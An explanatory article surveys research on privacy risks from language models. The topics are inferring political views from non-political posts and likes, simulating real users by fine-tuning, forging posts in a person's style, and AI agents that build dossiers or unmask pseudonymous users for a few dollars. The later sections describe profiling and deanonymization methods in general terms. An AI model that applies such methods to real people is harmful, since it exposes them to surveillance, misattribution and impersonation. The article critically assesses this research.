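In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Byunghwee Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on text from Debate.org and Reddit. From Debate.org, where pairs of users argued for and against a proposition, they took 22,265 arguments by 3,511 debaters who had named their party on the site, about half Republicans and half Democrats. From Reddit, they took the roughly 2,000 users whom they had labelled by their reception in two partisan forums. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each user, dropped any from those two forums, and combined the rest into one text per forum, which left about 23 texts per user.

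The researchers sorted the texts into 23 topics and counted everything outside "Politics" as general. Then they asked the models, one text at a time, whether the writer was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party, and how confident the model was from 1 to 5. The prompt did not allow "neither" as an answer.

Lee and colleagues reported their results as F1 scores averaged across Republicans and Democrats. The F1 score for Republicans combines the share of "Republican" labels that are correct with the share of actual Republicans that the model finds. When the two groups are about equal in size, the average is usually close to plain accuracy, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

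From a single general text, GPT-4o scored only 0.62 on Debate.org and 0.61 on Reddit. When the researchers combined all of a user's general texts, their best method reached 0.69 and 0.80. Texts about politics gave 0.75 and 0.83, so on Reddit a user's general texts were nearly as revealing as their political ones.

Lee and colleagues also trained five kinds of older classifier on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. On single general texts from Debate.org, the best of these scored 0.61, and GPT-4o's lead was not statistically significant. Its lead was larger at the user level, with 0.69 against 0.62 on Reddit in this comparison. But the researchers used GPT-4o's confidence when combining its answers, and gave the older classifiers only a simple vote because, they said, those classifiers produce no confidence scores. Some do, including logistic regression, which outputs a probability.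 With a simple vote for both, GPT-4o's lead on Reddit shrinks to 0.02.

The LLM was only modestly more accurate. More importantly, it needed no labelled users to learn from, so anyone who can write a prompt can now attempt to infer political views this way.

### The words that give people away

To find which words went with confident predictions, the researchers averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained each word. The averages for "Penny", "foods", "space" and "car" were among the lowest in their topics. Those for "Tesla" in Cars, "boomer" in Entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in Music were among the highest. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian", an electric-car brand, far more than Republicans did. Both groups used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally, so the model was presumably responding to what people said about those issues.

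A high average means that a word tends to appear in texts that are easy for the model, but it doesn't prove that the word caused the guess. To show that, someone would have to delete "Taylor Swift" from the comments and see whether the model's answers changed.

"Abortion" also shows how loosely the study uses the word "general", since debates about it could count as Health and debates about the minimum wage as Economics. On Reddit, the forums classed as general include r/climateskeptics (under Science), r/MarchAgainstNazis (Society) and r/AskLibertarians (Philosophy). Lee and colleagues therefore trained a filter to remove general texts that resembled political ones. GPT-4o's best user-level score on the remaining Reddit texts was 0.72, measured on half the users, compared with 0.80 before filtering. Some of the original performance therefore came from political content in texts labelled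 general, but much of it remained after filtering.

On Debate.org, arguments about religion predicted a user's party almost as well as arguments about politics did (0.74 against 0.75). Sports, music, fashion and films were much less predictive.

### Why more posts help, and why they help less than they should

Suppose a model guesses the party of Joan, the invented nurse, from each of 25 posts. Each guess has a 60% chance of being right, and the guesses are independent, like tosses of a slightly bent coin. The majority is right if at least 13 of the guesses are:

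P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 25. On average, 15 guesses will be right, and 12 or fewer will be right only about 15% of the time. With 101 posts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

One person's posts aren't independent, though. If Joan has tastes that are more common in the other party, many of her posts will mislead the model in the same direction. Imagine that two-thirds of users are typical of their party, and the model is right about 80% of their posts. The other third are untypical, and it is right about only 20% of theirs. The average is still 60%:

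⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%

A majority vote over 25 posts is right about nearly every typical user but wrong about nearly every atypical one. Because a third of users are atypical, overall accuracy is about 67%, and collecting more posts won't raise it. Combining posts makes predictions worse for atypical users, since a guess from a single post is right one time in five and the majority vote is almost never right.

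The Reddit results look more like this second case. On the filtered general texts, GPT-4o scored 0.58 for single texts and 0.61 for a simple majority vote over each user's texts. Users had about 21 general texts each before filtering. If the guesses had been independent, a vote over 21 texts would have scored roughly 0.77, and a vote over 15 would still have scored above 0.7. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.53 for single texts to 0.50 for the vote.

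The large gains came from a different rule, which took the majority of only the guesses the model was most confident about. This raised GPT-4o's score on the same texts to 0.72 and Llama's to 0.75. On the unfiltered Reddit texts, the rule used an average of 2.4 of GPT-4o's 21 guesses per user. The method worked mostly by finding one or two revealing texts and did not need to add up many faint hints, so a single comment about landlords could reveal Joan's politics even if she had otherwise posted only about running for a year.

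*Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) describes a similar vote over Polish Twitter users' posts, added one at a time up to 15. The F1 score reached 0.85 with 13 posts, but this was for users whose likes clearly favoured one party, for whom a vote should work best.

### Likes and follows

People who never comment still leave likes and follows. *AI & Social Media*, a University of Edinburgh news item about research on more than 2,000 Twitter accounts, reports that these predict people's views more accurately than what they write. The research supports this claim less strongly than the news item suggests.

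*Your Stance is Exposed!* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) used an existing set of tweets on five topics, which annotators had labelled as in favour, against or neither. One classifier was trained on the words of the tweet. Others used the accounts and websites in tweets that the person who posted the tweet had liked, or the accounts they followed. The table gives F-scores out of 100 for classifiers that had to answer "in favour" or "against", except in the last row.

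| Topic | Words of the tweet | Likes | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 61.9 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| Feminism | 52.2 | 52.6 | 60.9 |
| Climate change | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Abortion | 62.4 | 65.5 | 59.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 59.5 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| All five together | 69.8 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| All five, with "none" allowed | 68.5 | 62.9 | 62.0 |

Classifiers predicted people's stance on atheism better from their likes or their follows than from the words of the tweet. On feminism, follows did much better than the words, and likes did only slightly better. The climate change results don't show which works better, because the training data had 176 examples in favour and only 8 against, and the classifiers' identical scores are what they would get by always answering "in favour". Over all five topics, the advantage of likes and follows was less than two points, and it reversed when the classifiers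 could also answer "none". The best result, an F-score of 72.5, came from combining the tweet's words with the accounts and websites people interacted with. The university's "success rate of almost 75 per cent" appears to be this F-score, rounded up.

The comparison was also uneven. The text classifier had one tweet, while the likes came from an average of 1,801 tweets per user. However, the annotators had labelled that one tweet rather than the person, which favoured the text, and nobody asked the users for their own views.

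The difference nearly disappears when the methods have more equal data. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of methods on the same 655 users, this time giving the text models each user's wider tweet history. The best text model identified the user's party 97.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the best method using retweets, 96.7% for follows and 95.7% for likes. All these users had put political words such as "conservative" or "democrat" in their profiles, so the figures are far too high for the general public, but they suggest that an operator can use whichever kind of data is easiest to get.

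Political views are hard to hide because users who hide their likes can still reveal their views through the accounts they follow. Aldayel and Magdy found that the sets of accounts a user interacted with, liked and followed overlapped by less than 20%, yet each set predicted stance about equally well. Some of the useful accounts had nothing to do with the topic, such as the book site Goodreads, which helped predict stance on feminism.

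Aldayel and Magdy conclude that their method works for "silent users", who never post. That is plausible, but they did not test it, since everyone in their data had tweeted about the topic in question. People who stay silent may follow accounts that are less political, or hold weaker views.

### What friends reveal

Friends' data might compensate when someone shares very little. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. They estimated each user's entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word given the earlier ones. It was typically about 6.6 bits, which is like choosing among 2⁶·⁶ ≈ 97 equally likely words, although users had vocabularies of about 5,000 words. They used the entropy to calculate an upper limit on how often any algorithm could guess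 the next word correctly.

That limit averaged 53% when predictions used the user's own past posts. The posts of eight or nine contacts alone were enough to match it. Extrapolating to more contacts, the researchers estimated a limit of about 61% from contacts alone and 64% from contacts and user together. The ratio of these two limits is their best-known result, that a platform could keep about 95% of the achievable accuracy after a person deletes their account.

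The 95% is less alarming than it sounds. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts with random users, or with random posts written at about the same times, the limit on predicting a person's next word still reached 51%, which is 80% of 64%. Most of the predictability comes from ordinary English and from everyone discussing the same news. Real friends did add about ten percentage points, but the researchers were predicting words and did not try to predict anyone's opinions.

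Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, predicted two personal traits, sexual orientation and relationship status. A "shadow profile" is a set of guesses about information a person has not given the platform. When a member uploads an address book, the platform learns whom that member knows, including people without accounts. If friends tend to share a trait, the platform can use members' profiles to guess that trait for people without accounts. Garcia traced the growth of a network and found that predictions improved as it gained members and as more of them shared their contacts, and that each effect strengthened the other. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) had already used data from Friendster, a forerunner of Facebook, to study the same problem for members who left a detail out of their profiles.

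In Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, Garcia specified that platforms could build such profiles, not that they do. The traits he studied did not include political views, but those also cluster among friends. The results for follows suggest that the same approach would work at least for committed partisans.

Joan therefore can't keep her politics private just by never mentioning them. Staying quiet still helps, because general texts reveal less than political ones and an observer can infer only what her views probably are. But it protects her less than people might expect, and part of that protection depends on whether her colleagues share their address books.

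### Debaters and ordinary users

All these results come from unusually political people. Debate.org users argued as a hobby and volunteered their party affiliation, and the Reddit users had earned approval in a partisan forum. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to people who reveal less.

*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) tested a standard classifier on American politicians, on users who declared a side in their profiles, and on "modest" users who sometimes mentioned politics but declared no side. Methods with published accuracies above 90% reached barely 65% on the modest users. A classifier trained on politicians correctly classified 91% of other politicians but only 11% of modest users, much worse than chance. Even the modest group was more political than average, since only 262 of 10,000 people were suitable for it.

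Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, avoided relying on declared partisans by asking 3,938 Twitter users to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They also collected users who followed four prominent politicians on one side and none of four on the other. Pelrine and colleagues report that the accuracy of the study's method ranged from 62.5% to 97.2% depending on the users, and was highest for those who followed the politicians. About a tenth of the survey respondents chose "apathetic" or "other" instead of a point on the scale, and a model prompted to answer only "Republican" or "Democratic" would assign them all to a party.

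These methods are older, and a current LLM would probably do better than 65% on the modest users. The closest evidence comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, whose survey participants were not chosen for their interest in politics. GPT-4o correctly classified more than half of them as liberal, moderate or conservative. It also had to find the posts itself, so the result isn't directly comparable with those on partisans.

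The objection is right that nobody should expect 0.80, let alone 97%, from a random sample of users. Inaccurate labels can also mislead researchers. When Pelrine and colleagues swapped labels at random to imitate the range of published accuracies, the least accurate labels roughly halved the political polarisation they measured. But the objection does less to remove the privacy risk, because a campaign with data on millions of people can ignore low-confidence predictions and act on the rest. In Lee and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's most confident predictions about single texts scored above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the least confident.

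### People who don't fit the pattern

A cultural clue is useful because it is more common on one side. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who post about Rivians are Democrats. A model with no other information will be most accurate if it labels all 100 as Democrats, but it will then misclassify every Republican among them.

Most clues to political views in non-political posts are weak. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found that very conservative users wrote more about God, prayer and family than very liberal ones. The strongest of these correlations, for a group of words including "god", "thankful" and "pray", was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Between moderate conservatives and moderate liberals, the correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1%. A model that treats prayers as a sign of conservatism will therefore misclassify many devout liberals, and the clue is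 even less reliable for people near the middle.

LLMs have some protection against this error because they can interpret arguments as well as count words. If a devout user argues for higher welfare spending, that argument is better evidence of their politics than the prayers they post. The risk is greatest for people who never post about politics, because the model can use only their religion, hobbies and tastes. Lee and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o made more mistakes about people with tastes unusual for their party, so the size of the problem is unknown. A survey that asked people about their party and their tastes could measure it.

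Confidence scores may not catch these mistakes, because a model can be confident but wrong about a post full of familiar cultural signals. If a campaign gets Joan's party wrong, she receives the wrong leaflet, but if a government agency monitoring posts makes the same mistake, she may come under suspicion for a view she doesn't hold. However the law treats inferred opinions, she will have no post stating that view to delete or explain.

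## Models trained to reply as a particular user

Given a user's past replies, an LLM can write a new one in that user's name on any topic. Researchers have begun to measure how closely such replies match what people really say.

One reason to build these models is that platforms are hard to experiment on. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) note in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to public debate. Testing whether a different way of ranking posts would make arguments less hostile, for example, requires changing the ranking and observing the effect. Simulated users allow such tests without exposing anyone to harmful rankings, but the results are useful only if the simulated users behave like real people.

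### Predicting the last reply

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Nils Schwager and colleagues tested the models on one reply at a time. They collected English and German replies from X, mostly from political circles, and Luxembourgish reader comments from the news site of RTL, Luxembourg's main broadcaster. They dropped exchanges with links or images, because the models could read only text, and grouped the rest by user. They kept at most the latest 30 exchanges from each user and left out users with fewer than four.

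A model had to predict the text of the last reply in each user's history, given the 3 to 29 earlier exchanges and the post that the user was answering. For each language, the researchers used the histories of 3,800 people for training and those of 650 others for testing.

They ran the test on three small open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral), before and after fine-tuning. With Llama in English, they also varied the information about the user, giving the model the raw history, a written biography, both or neither. A much larger model wrote the biographies from the same history, without the held-out reply. Each biography described who the user is, how they write, what they believe and how they behave online. Joan's would presumably mention night shifts and her dislike of landlords.

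The main score was embedding distance. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** is the list for the generated reply and **b** the list for the real one, the distance is

d = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

This is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Llama's average distances in English were:

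| Information about the user | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| History | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Biography and history | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, the history was much more useful than the biography. With only a biography, Llama's replies were almost five times as long as the real ones, because the prompt didn't show how short replies on X usually are. After fine-tuning, adding the biography to the history barely helped. Schwager and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give models people's actual behaviour where they can. This means a system could use Joan's politics without producing a label that she could see or dispute.

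### What a fall from 0.420 to 0.397 means

When Llama had both the biography and the history, fine-tuning reduced the average distance between its replies and the real ones by about 5%. The change is much larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it isn't just chance variation in the model's wording.

Fine-tuning mostly taught Llama what replies on X generally look like, rather than how particular users reply. The fine-tuned model scored 0.418 without any information about the user, which is about as good as the original model with a full history and biography. Adding information about the user improved the fine-tuned model's score by only 0.021. A useful further test would be to give the model a different user's history and see how much of that improvement remains.

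There is no distance at which a reply becomes correct, so a distance of 0.397 also doesn't mean that about 60% of the replies were right. The distance depends partly on wording. One user in the study offered condolences to someone whose father had just died. The original Llama and the fine-tuned model both expressed the same sympathy, but the fine-tuned model's wording was closer to the user's, and its distance was 0.16 compared with 0.29 for the original. That difference is more than five times the average gain from fine-tuning.

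The average can also hide serious mistakes. Another user answered a complaint about a pointless meeting with a laughing emoji and "Story of my life." The original model replied "That is annoying" (distance 0.22), while the fine-tuned model replied "You should be grateful you have a job" (0.58). The real user had sympathised with the person complaining, but the fine-tuned model's reply tells them off. The larger distance reflects this error, but one such case barely affects an average over 650 users. The paper's examples are a selection, so they don't show how often fine-tuning reverses someone's attitude.

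Models trained to reply as a particular user may quite often express the opposite of that user's opinion. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested several training methods on 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews and replies to political blogs. Ordinary fine-tuning on people's replies gave the worst results. The models picked up the users' tone, but their replies "frequently hold opposite opinions". This is probably because fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing a reply word by word, and "I'd vote for that" differs from "I'd never vote for that" by only one word.

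Wu and colleagues instead rewarded their model for matching such things as the person's stance, emotions and goals. It had the best average score, but that was only 13.2 out of 100, compared with roughly 10 for the model they started from. The scoring is strict. For the political blogs, *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) explains that an LLM judge lists up to three main points the person made, scores the generated comment on how well it covers them, and deducts a penalty for irrelevant, contradictory or invented material. If a generated comment caught half of what Joan said (0.5) but made up a rent increase (a penalty of 0.4, say), it would get 0.1. A score of 13.2 therefore means that the typical reply missed most of the person's points or added things they hadn't said, not that 13% of the replies were right.

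### Worse results in smaller languages

Schwager and colleagues also measured BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words and short phrases the generated and real replies share. These are Llama's results with both the biography and the history:

| Language | Distance before | Distance after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.420 | 0.397 | 0.053 | 0.083 |
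| German | 0.509 | 0.504 | 0.065 | 0.095 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.579 | 0.605 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

In German, fine-tuning brought the phrasing closer to the users' own but hardly changed the replies' distance in meaning from the real ones, and Qwen3's distance rose slightly. In Luxembourgish, all three models' replies moved further from the real ones in meaning, although they looked more like real comments. For example, fine-tuning brought Ministral's replies, which had been three times too long, to about the right length. Similarity in meaning also fell when measured with an embedding model made for Luxembourgish, so the main embedding model's weakness in the language probably doesn't explain the decline.

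The likely explanation is that the models knew too little Luxembourgish to begin with. Comments from 3,800 users could teach them the usual length and common phrases, but not how to understand an argument. Training one model on all three languages didn't help. Larger models might do better, but Schwager and colleagues did not test any in Luxembourgish.

Scores for the three languages aren't strictly comparable. The Luxembourgish users were commenting on news articles, on a site where moderators remove abuse, and their comments may be harder to predict. German has a higher BLEU score than English despite its greater distance. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning within each language is safer, and is enough to show that fine-tuning can make a simulation look better while its content gets worse.

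In 2025, Münker and colleagues found a much wider gap between English and German. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model raised the BLEU score for replies from 0.019 to 0.239 in English, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 in German. They had collected 17.8 million English replies and 185,000 German ones, so the difference in data may explain part of the gap. They also concentrated on the most active users, whose habits may be easier to learn. This could be why their English score is almost three times what Schwager and colleagues later got from a larger model.

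They also had trouble measuring the German results because their software for recognising emotions and topics, developed for English, performed erratically on German posts. People who write in smaller languages may therefore get both worse imitations and worse tools for detecting the errors.

### Likes, shares and silence

To simulate Joan's behaviour on a platform, a model must also predict whether she reacts to a post at all, and how. In *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?*, Qiu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to 200 popular tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The model had to predict whether a user would retweet the post, quote it with a comment, or "rewrite" it by posting a separate tweet on the same subject. The 3,990 cases were divided equally among the three, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

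Without information about the user, the LLMs reached only 33% to 35% accuracy. With basic profile data, DeepSeek-R1 reached 53.2%. The best result was 57.1%, from BERT, a much older and smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled cases. Adding examples of the user's past reactions to the prompt reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 33.7% but improved the tweets it generated. In an evaluation by another LLM, 70% of these tweets had the same stance as the real ones.

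The "rewrite" category may include users who were writing about vaccines without having seen the popular tweet, because Qiu and colleagues counted any sufficiently similar tweet from the following week.

Newer models do better on a related task. *PsyMemBehav* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used records of 5,862 people on Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, with about 950 actions each. A model had to identify which post or comment in a thread the person had responded to, and whether they had commented, liked or reposted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right target 59.5% of the time and the right action 66.1%. An open model with 27 billion parameters scored 47.9% and 56.6% before the researchers fine-tuned it, and 65.3% and 71.4% afterwards on people who were not in its training data.

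The fine-tuned model also wrote better replies than GPT-5.4 by most measures, but not by stance. An LLM judge rated how closely the replies matched the user's position, giving the fine-tuned model 68.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 69.3. Human raters who checked 150 replies gave stance scores about four points lower on average than the judge's.

All of these results are for occasions when the person did something. Zhang and colleagues had no record of the posts that people saw and ignored, so their model never had the option of doing nothing. BluePrint does include that option. Joan ignores nearly everything in her feed, so a simulation that reacted to every thread would imitate her poorly, even if it always chose the right kind of reaction.

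Münker and colleagues tried to predict whether a user would reply to a post at all. Their English model was right about 97.8% of the time on equal numbers of answered and unanswered posts, compared with about 70% for the German one. They counted every post in their collection that the user hadn't answered as a decision not to reply, though the user may never have seen it. In a real feed, users also reply to far fewer than half of the posts they see. If a user sees 100 posts and replies to one, the English model, at the same error rate, would probably flag that post but also about two of the other 99, so only about a third of its predicted replies would be real.

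### Invented posts in a real person's style

Schwager and colleagues warn that their techniques could be used to create "convincing but fabricated posts that could be attributed to real people". They also mention fake campaigns that appear to come from many different users, and propaganda tailored to particular audiences. An attacker can imitate someone using only their public replies, without breaking into their account.

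For example, someone could circulate a fake screenshot in which Joan tells a struggling tenant to be grateful for having a roof. Low scores on the prediction tests don't rule this out, because those tests measure how well a model predicts what Joan would say, while a forger chooses the message and needs the model only to imitate her style. Even without a forger, a model that captures tone better than opinion is a risk, because its mistakes may sound like her.

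Evidence is mixed on how convincing the style of the generated replies is. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) used three past exchanges per user to generate replies to a fourth post with Qwen3, both before and after fine-tuning. They published 1,000 cases each in English and German. They then trained a classifier to distinguish human replies from the two kinds of generated ones. Its average F1 score was 0.70 in English and 0.73 in German, where random guessing would give about 0.33. Replies from the original model were the easiest to recognise, with scores of 0.80 and 0.83. Their sentences were more complicated and their tone more cheerful than is typical of replies on X. The classifier scored only 0.64 to 0.69 on the human replies and those from the fine-tuned model.

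Such a classifier checks for signs of machine writing, but it can't determine whether Joan wrote a particular reply. Forensic linguists approach that question by comparing a disputed text with a person's known writing. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) tested several forensic methods on emails, text messages and tweets that GPT-4o had written in imitation of real people. The methods did not attribute the imitations to the people imitated, and some rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

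More recent models also have difficulties. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six of them to imitate 100 product reviewers. Most did poorly, and the closest match, Gemini 3 Pro, relied heavily on copying the reviewers' own phrases. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Gemini came close to the formality and sentence structure of people on a science forum, but understated their joy and overstated their anger.

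These findings are less reassuring for a single fake post. Neither impersonation study tested models fine-tuned on a person's writing. In their tests on tweets, Zeng and Nini also gave the forensic methods about 500 words and punctuation marks of disputed text, whereas a forged reply may have a dozen.

Most readers don't run such tests, and Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which people failed to notice that an LLM had imitated someone. People can also be deceived without an LLM. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie in 2012 and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her habit of using semicolons, but forensic linguists later noticed that he used them differently. Joan's employer is unlikely to hire a linguist to examine a screenshot.

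Schwager and colleagues share their fine-tuned models and data only on request and for scientific use. However, their code is public, and fine-tuning a model on the Next Reply dataset took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor, so someone who has collected the posts could train their own.

### Whether realism requires copying real people

The X users in these studies had not explicitly consented to models learning and reproducing the way they write, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the material is very sensitive. *TWICE* (Jin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) simulated how people's tweets change after life events, using a dataset of 34,330 users, 26,131 of whom had disclosed mental-health conditions on Twitter. The researchers warn of impersonation and leaks of sensitive traits, and they did not release the generated tweets.

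Using invented people would avoid this, but Münker and colleagues argue that it would defeat the purpose. Findings from a simulation apply to the real world only if the simulation is realistic, and showing that requires comparing its users with real individuals. Testing an invented persona this way needs real people's data, and a persona that passes behaves so much like a real person that it is again close to a copy of one.

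They responded by withholding their fitted models and data and publishing only aggregate results, which makes the work harder to replicate. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they promise to release the datasets once a venue accepts it. Zhang and colleagues plan to publish their data and models with random codes in place of usernames. This gives users limited protection, because anyone may be able to find the author of a public post by searching for its wording.

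The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, since checking a simulation against reality requires real data. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) supports it with an experiment on how people revise their views after reading others' messages. Simulations that lacked realistic data, especially about people's initial positions, diverged from the human participants' behavior.

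But those participants took part in a study, so the argument shows that researchers need real people's data, not that they need to take it without asking. One of the collections that Zeng and Nini used includes donated text messages. Wu and colleagues paid 111 people to answer a Reddit post and then compare their answer with three simulated ones. The participants agreed to have their writing published. They rated the new model's reply as the most similar to theirs 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. However, the models' training data came from public sources, not from these participants.

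Studies can also recruit larger numbers of volunteers. The 2013 Facebook study had more than 58,000, while Schwager and colleagues used 4,450 people per language. Recruiting that many would be much harder in Luxembourgish. Only 21,427 people commented on the RTL site over about 12 years, so the researchers would have needed about one in five of them to agree.

People who post abuse may be the least willing to donate their posting history, although a study of hostile arguments needs them most. A donated exchange also includes a post by someone else, who hasn't agreed to its use. Researchers could ask that person for consent too, or have volunteers reply to posts written for the study, though the conversation would then be less natural.

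Consent doesn't resolve the second part of the dilemma, because a good model of a willing donor is still a near-replica of her. Someone who obtained it could make her appear to say things she never said. Researchers would need to tell donors about this risk in advance, control access to the model, and delete it if a donor withdrew. The same applies to digital twins built from people's survey answers.

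However, a simulation needs near-replicas of users only if it must be accurate about each person. Testing a new feed may only require the crowd as a whole to behave realistically, which researchers can check against totals without keeping anyone's history. Zhang and colleagues made such comparisons and found that mutual replies were much too common in simulated threads. In real threads, 4.3% of the pairs of users who interacted had each replied to the other, compared with 12.1% for the researchers' own model, 18.2% for GPT-5.4 and 37.5% for GPT-5.

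Münker and colleagues have good reason to want more than matching totals, because totals can be right by accident. Suppose a simulation wrongly makes half the tenants oppose rent control and an equal number of landlords support it. The errors cancel out, so the overall level of support is correct, but if the new feed shows tenants more posts about rents, the simulation will predict the wrong reaction. Checks on individuals can catch this error, and might need only a few hundred informed volunteers. The rest of the simulated crowd could then be invented people who match the population only in aggregate.

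## Dossiers and digital twins: how much a prediction says about one person

In late 2026, researchers showed that an AI agent could write a long and mostly correct file on a private individual for about $100. Another group gave an LLM a person's answers to more than 500 survey questions, but it predicted their answers to new questions poorly. These results are compatible because the agent mostly looked for recorded facts, such as an address or a marriage, while the LLM had to estimate opinions that people had never written down.

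### An investigation for $100

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a person and writes a dossier, using only sources that anyone can query online. About 140 volunteers agreed to let it investigate them. The agent needed only a name and enough extra information to rule out other people with the same name, according to a Russian news report on the study (Antipov, 2026, *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*). The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs.

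Of these volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire. On average, they rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate of the time a human would need to produce something similar was 30 hours. About 80% found at least one fact they thought was extremely hard to discover. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, quotes a volunteer whose dossier exposed an affair by showing that two relationships had overlapped. Another volunteer was certain that their home address appeared nowhere online, but the agent had worked it out.

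The researchers also hired three professional investigators and compared them with the AI on 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. After about four hours per case, they answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The AI reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had managed to answer.

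The sample was only seven people, and Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses or visit places, which is a large part of their job. The cost comparison therefore applies only to online research, and a detective given a week for fieldwork might have done much better. But online research is the part that someone could repeat for thousands of people.

The accuracy rating also needs some caution, because people judge descriptions of themselves generously. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving all his students the same vague personality sketch, which they rated above 4 out of 5 for accuracy on average. People are much less likely to agree by accident with a specific claim, such as their sister's name. A closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers provides better evidence: about 3% of the claims were false, and another 2% could not be settled.

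Even so, almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake. That is what a low error rate produces in a long document. Suppose a dossier makes 200 separate claims, and each has a 3% chance of being false:

expected false claims = 200 × 0.03 = 6

P(no false claims) = 0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false claims the researchers assessed could have caused serious harm. At that rate, a little over half of these 200-claim dossiers would contain at least one such claim. Some errors were funny, as when the agent found a Facebook page for a family's cat and took the cat to be a volunteer's sister. But it also wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career.

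### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

A dossier starts from a name, but many people post without giving theirs. Three of the four researchers behind the dossiers had already worked on identifying such people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave agents pseudonymous profiles, including some from the technology forum Hacker News, and had them try to identify the owners. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, an agent correctly identified about two-thirds of 338 Hacker News users, with a false-positive rate of about 10%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

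According to the researchers' summary, reproduced in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026), a handful of comments can be enough for an LLM to infer where someone lives, what they do and what interests them. The agent then searches the web for a person who fits. A guess that an anonymous user is a nurse who runs is therefore only a lead. If it is wrong, the candidates it turns up will probably not match on other details, and the agent can drop them. Several weak guesses can lead to a reliable identification because the agent can compare them with a real person.

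Finding the right person gets harder as the number of candidates grows. iTnews' *AI can unmask online users for just a few dollars each* reports a projection that, in a pool of one million people, the system would correctly identify about 35% of users, and about 90% of the names it gave would be correct. For 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, that would mean about 350 named correctly, 611 left unnamed and 39 attributed to the wrong person, who would be blamed for a stranger's posts.

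### Twins built from 500 answers

A digital twin is a model that answers questions as a particular real person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of people in a large American survey panel. The panel members had spent almost two and a half hours answering questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping. The researchers put all of each person's answers into the prompt of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and asked it to answer new questions as that person.

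The same people then answered the new questions themselves. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The researchers registered the outcomes and main measures in advance, so they could not pick flattering ones afterwards.

They scored each answer by how far the twin was from the person:

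accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ length of the scale

If Joan, the invented nurse, answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's. They compared the full twins with versions given less information.

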